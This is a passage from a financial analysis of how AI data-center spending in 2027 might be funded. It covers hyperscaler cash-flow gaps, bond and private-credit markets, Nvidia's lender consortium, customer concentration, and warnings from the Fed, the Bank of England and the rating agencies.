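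| Growth in operating cash flow in 2027 | Operating cash flow, billions of dollars | Gap if spending is $1,300 billion | Gap if spending is $1,040 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 707 | 593 | 333 |
| 10% | 778 | 522 | 262 |
| 20% | 849 | 451 | 191 |
| 30% | 919 | 381 | 121 |

Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29% over the past year, while Alphabet's fell by 13% in its latest quarter, so 20% growth for the whole group is a fairly optimistic guess. With that growth, spending 20% less would reduce the gap by more than half. The companies would still spend $1.04 trillion, about 20% more than S&P expects them to spend in 2026. They would lose revenue mostly in 2028 and later, when the data centers they didn't build would have opened.

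The table slightly overstates how much the companies need to borrow because S&P's spending forecast includes SpaceX, while the cash flow does not. But it also leaves out dividends and the tax that companies such as Meta pay on employees' shares, both of which use up cash. Adding the companies together also hides some of the borrowing, because Oracle can't spend Microsoft's spare cash.

New shares could cover much of the smaller gap. In 2026 Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold, or arranged to sell, at least $150 billion of shares. If the companies raised as much again in 2027, they would need to borrow or take from savings about $40 billion if the gap is $191 billion, or about $300 billion if it is $451 billion. Palihapitiya's forecast is therefore safe if the companies carry out their plans, but much less safe if they cut back and keep selling shares.

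### The autumn lull and what followed

AI debt issuance fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to figures attributed to the Financial Times. Papai had predicted a quiet autumn before AI bonds fell in October, so the drop in issuance doesn't necessarily show that lenders were losing interest. He expected one more senior bond from a hyperscaler and a few data center deals in the fourth quarter, about half the volume of any comparable period since the AI buildout began.

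The lull probably happened largely because the companies had already raised enough money to wait. Five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion from bonds and shares by 10 June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

Borrowing costs rose in October, which gave companies another reason to wait. CoreWeave's bond yields jumped to about 15%, and the planned SpaceX financing became more expensive. But the hyperscalers soon resumed borrowing. In November Meta sold about $25 billion of bonds and Oracle sold $10 billion, while Alphabet was raising €6 billion. The vehicle buying chips for SpaceX sold another $44 billion. These deals total about $86 billion, nearly four times the September total, although the Financial Times may count different kinds of deals.

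Borrowing had become more expensive but was still possible. Oracle paid up to 8.65%, and the largest group of notes from SpaceX's vehicle yielded 8.259%, according to Mark. S&P expects these conditions to continue in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). It thinks credit is unlikely to shut off entirely, but weaker borrowers may pay more and lose access sooner.

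### How much more bond investors can take

In July the market was already struggling to absorb AI bonds. 赵's *AI债务泡沫要破了？* ("Is the AI debt bubble about to burst?") describes a report by Papai that $25 billion of new supply was now enough to strain the market, whereas it had once taken more than $75 billion. Investors were demanding higher premiums mainly from the companies that kept borrowing. In one week the spread on Meta's ten-year bonds rose by 16 basis points and Alphabet's by 12, while the average investment-grade spread rose by only two.

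Large investors limit how much they lend to any one company or industry, however safe it looks. Amanda Lyman, who leads credit strategy at Goldman, estimated in July that hyperscalers could add about $510 billion of debt before they owed as much as the big American banks. At Papai's projected pace for 2027, they and the chipmakers would sell that much debt in a year and a half. Hyperscalers could legally owe more than the banks, but investors would have to accept an unusual concentration of debt in a few technology companies.

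Investors can also buy new bank bonds with the money they get back from maturing ones, an advantage for banks that a comparison of totals misses. Papai puts the bank bonds due for repayment in 2027 and 2028 at about $180 billion, even on a narrow count. The $45 billion due from hyperscalers and chipmakers will cover only a small part of what they plan to sell, so the rest has to come from savers' new money or from investors who sell something else.

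Lenders could raise some of the money by selling government bonds. Cembalest of JPMorgan calculated that the 2026 borrowing of the hyperscalers and Nvidia equalled 68% of the US Treasury's new long-term borrowing, after adjusting for how long each bond runs. Palihapitiya warned about a rise in the ten-year Treasury yield to 6%, and AI companies may help to cause that rise because they need long-term money at the same time as a government with large deficits.

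Even so, a 6% yield would not stop the hyperscalers from borrowing. It would be 0.93 percentage points above early December's 5.07%, adding about $4.2 billion a year in interest on $450 billion of new borrowing, which is less than 1% of their operating cash flow. The higher yield would hurt neoclouds and developers much more.

Lenders would lose money too, even if nobody defaulted. If a company sold a ten-year bond at 6.57% and yields then rose by 0.93 points, the bond's price would fall to about 94 cents on the dollar. An investor who held it to maturity would still be repaid in full, but a fund might have to sell at the lower price if its investors wanted their money back.

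### Nvidia's plan to mobilize $500 billion

In August Nvidia announced a plan to help customers who were struggling to borrow. Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR said they would work together to raise more than $500 billion for data centers, power plants and chips. Nvidia would introduce a customer to one of the six firms, which would decide whether to lend. David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, said the idea came from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

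The firms had signed only memorandums of understanding, which state intent but don't oblige anyone to lend. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* calls the $500 billion an ambitious target, spread over several years. It also argues that the plan itself is a warning sign, because projects with proven income and durable collateral wouldn't need a special group of lenders.

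That argument is reasonable for startups without long-term customers. It is weaker for the plan as a whole, because lenders sometimes need time to learn how to value a new kind of security. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, compared AI lending with the mortgage-backed securities market he started working in during the 1970s. He meant this as encouragement. Those securities let millions of people borrow more cheaply, but careless lending through the same market led to the 2008 financial crisis.

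Nvidia would benefit from the plan because customers who can borrow buy more chips, but it is unclear how much risk it will take. If it guarantees some of the loans, a slump would reduce its sales and also leave it owing money to lenders. Without any guarantees, the six firms will have to be as careful as any other lender, and they may still refuse the customers who were struggling to borrow.

Huang, who proposed the plan, resigned on 12 November, Lichtenberg reports. Its members have kept lending, and four of the six, or their clients, took part in the November financing of Nvidia chips for SpaceX. If that deal counted towards the plan's target, it would make up almost 9% of the total. But the financing went to a company with large resources of its own, not to the small customers Nvidia said it wanted to help.

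### Musk's warning about delays

On 21 November, Elon Musk said that a gap of even a few months between paying for computing equipment and running it could leave the industry short of hundreds of billions of dollars. "Where will that come from?" he asked, according to Mark. Musk was describing a need for working capital, which arises because a company has to pay for its chips when they arrive, but customers generally pay only once the chips are running.

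If servers make up 60% of the $1.3 trillion that S&P forecasts, the same share as in Alphabet's 2026 plan, the six companies will buy about $65 billion of servers a month. A three-month wait for power or cooling would leave about $195 billion of servers idle at any time.

That fits Musk's "hundreds of billions", but most of it is already counted in the companies' capital expenditure, which includes the price of the servers. The delay adds to the shortfall only by postponing customers' payments. CoreWeave says its chips earn back their cost in two and a half years, or 40% a year. At that rate, a three-month delay to a full year's purchases would postpone about $78 billion of cash, some from 2027 and some from 2028. That would raise the $451 billion gap by up to a sixth.

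A large company could cover this from savings, but a small one might not be able to, and its lenders could lose patience before the power arrived. Customers can help by paying early, as Oracle's and CoreWeave's have done, and suppliers can help by waiting for their money, but both arrangements shift the need for cash to other companies in the industry.

Musk was finishing a $44 billion chip financing when he spoke, so he knew the problem well. He also gains if rivals with less cash find it harder to borrow.

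### A shortage with few customers

Lenders' best protection is that people want more computing than the industry can supply. On the 17 October podcast, Ben Horowitz said Andy Jassy had told him the day before that Amazon was short of everything and that Jassy didn't expect normal supply before the end of 2028, according to 鲍. This is second-hand, and Jassy also uses the shortage to justify spending $220 billion in 2026. But Oracle and CoreWeave have both renewed contracts for old chips at higher prices, which their customers would have little reason to accept if newer chips were easy to get.

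Palihapitiya has more doubts about the customers than about the shortage. In remarks quoted by Lange, he said in October that 1% of companies account for 90% of spending on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. He said unprofitable startups backed by venture capital account for 80% of that 90%. If he is right, these startups make up 72% of all spending on tokens. If they halved their spending, total sales would fall by 36%, even if every other customer spent the same amount as before.

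He also said that pension funds and foundations invest in venture capital funds, which invest in startups. The startups spend the money on growth and ask the same funds for more when it runs out. Palihapitiya gave no source for his percentages, and a startup that is unprofitable today may have good reasons to spend. Still, cloud companies' AI revenue also appears to come from a small number of customers. According to IEEE ComSoc, OpenAI accounted for between 50% and 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026, or $24.1 billion.

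Lenders can't easily avoid this concentration by making many loans. The investment firm Ares reviewed more than 100 financings of data centers and similar projects over 12 months. The financings had different borrowers, structures and credit ratings, but Ares concluded that the risk in all of them depended on eight companies: Meta, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

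The shortage and the concentration can both be real, since a few customers with a lot of investors' money can buy everything the industry makes. The risk to lenders depends on how long those customers can keep paying. Anthropic may have about $210 billion in cash after its IPO, and it owes much of its rent whether or not its sales grow. A sudden collapse in demand therefore seems less likely in 2027 than later in the decade, when the biggest buyers may have spent what they raised.

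A Brookings analysis cited by IEEE ComSoc estimates that AI infrastructure would have to bring in about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn a 10% return before the cost of debt. Anthropic's current revenue is about $68 billion a year, less than 2% of that. The estimate assumes that about 183 gigawatts of new data centers will be finished by 2032, little more than a third of the 509 gigawatts announced or planned. Companies could stop building sooner if customers didn't appear, but their lenders would still hold loans on the data centers already built.

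### What private lenders charged for AI risk

Private lenders were charging AI companies almost the same as other borrowers at the start of 2026. In January the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, found that spreads averaged 6.2 percentage points on private loans to companies connected with AI and 6.1 on all other private loans. Palihapitiya cited the study in his October post on private credit, and webindia123 reported his conclusion that lenders might be underestimating the risk, shareholders might be overestimating future profits, or both.

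An extra 0.1 points gives lenders very little protection. If a lender loses 60% of a loan when the borrower defaults, the extra 0.1 points covers one additional default a year for every 600 loans. If AI borrowers defaulted one percentage point more often each year, lenders would lose another 0.6 points and receive only 0.1 points to cover the loss.

But averages can't show that lenders made a mistake. Similar spreads could be fair if the AI loans had better security, shorter terms or larger borrowers than the other loans. The finding also predates the largest private deals of 2026 and the October fall in AI bonds, and lenders have since become more selective. CoreWeave's four main chip loans of 2026 had spreads from 2.25 to 5.5 points, depending mostly on the customer. All four were below the BIS average, which suggests the average mostly reflects smaller or weaker borrowers.

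Private credit funds could also lose money if AI succeeds. Palihapitiya noted that direct loans to American borrowers grew from $96 billion in 2010 to $2.4 trillion in 2025, and that more than $1 trillion of this went to software and technology companies. Many of those borrowers sell software that AI could replace. If a fund also lends to data centers, their success wouldn't make up for its losses on software loans, because a lender earns only interest however well a borrower does.

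### Who would lose

Shareholders would lose first and probably most. At $625 a share, Meta was worth about $1.6 trillion, so a 10% fall in its share price would cost its owners about $160 billion. By comparison, IEEE ComSoc cites research from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that estimates credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion from a severe fall in AI debt. That is about 5% to 13% of the $1.1 trillion of public AI debt estimated by the Fed.

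Shareholders in other companies would suffer too. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers to account for 52% of capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 30% in 2025 and 13% in 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). Suppliers of chips, cables and generators would lose sales if the five cut spending at the same time.

A lender's risk depends largely on which part of a deal it bought. Lichtenberg reports that the riskier parts of data center debt belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies, which lend to mid-sized businesses and often trade on a stock exchange. Insurers and pension funds also hold many of the safer bonds. They can wait for repayment, so a fall in prices hurts them less than a default would.

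Some private credit funds are already short of cash. The Fed found that business development companies' prices had fallen and that funds were still limiting withdrawals, according to 樊. The limits protect the remaining investors, because a fund forced to sell its loans quickly would get poor prices. But a fund has less to lend when more investors leave than join, and AI companies are counting on private credit for part of their 2027 plans.

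The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, financing vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. This is far more than they could plausibly lose, because some of it is lending to companies as strong as Microsoft, and a private credit fund's investors take losses before its banks do.

Suppose a fund has made $10 billion of loans, half with investors' money and half with money borrowed from a bank. If a fifth of its loans are to AI projects and those lose 40% of their value, the fund loses $800 million. Its investors lose 16% of what they put in, and the bank loses nothing because the investors absorb the first $5 billion of losses. The bank may still refuse to lend the fund more, which would make it harder for borrowers with no connection to AI to get loans.

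### Warnings from regulators and rating agencies

The Fed's November report included its first section on debt in the data center buildout. The Fed compared the boom with the telecom investment of the late 1990s and said AI investment could soon be growing faster. It also noted an important difference: the hyperscalers' strong cash flows had limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026. The Fed considered the banking system sound, with capital near record levels.

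Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr was more concerned about opaque financing, which he warned can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who don't know which funds hold the bad loans may withdraw money from every fund.

In September and October, 87% of the 23 financial professionals the Fed surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% of the 20 it surveyed earlier in the year. The earlier group was most worried about geopolitics and oil, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. Both groups were small, and the increase amounts to about ten people. Respondents' concerns also included share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks, so the 87% doesn't measure fear of AI debt alone.

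The Bank of England has focused on joint ventures, special purpose vehicles and circular financing, in which the same large companies act as investors, customers and suppliers. It says these arrangements can obscure who carries the risk, and that weaker borrowers face higher refinancing costs. The Bank is testing how private markets would cope with a severe shock. EconoTimes reports that the Bank will give an update in early 2027 and publish the full results in the second quarter. Lenders will have made many of their decisions about 2027 by then.

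Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, began warning about hidden AI borrowing between February and May 2026. It also cites Moody's, which counted $662 billion of data center leases that the five largest American hyperscalers had signed but not started by the end of 2025. The Fed's figure for the middle of 2026 was more than $1 trillion, but it covered seven companies.

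Rating agencies are less pessimistic than the gloomiest investors, but they agree that the risk is rising. On 30 November Moody's said that the companies' growing reliance on debt would increase the risk to banks, private credit funds and other lenders. S&P believes that the biggest technology companies probably have more AI-related liabilities than outsiders know about (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). S&P still saw no need to change their ratings.

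Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said some of these liabilities could come from implicit guarantees. A hyperscaler may have no legal duty to rescue a data center developer or a small AI company, but may do so anyway because it needs the computing power. Habib said S&P couldn't yet estimate how much debt this might add, 财联社 reports. He thought the greatest threat to the ratings was that the expected profits wouldn't arrive, and said S&P might change its view if it became clear that the companies couldn't sustain their spending.
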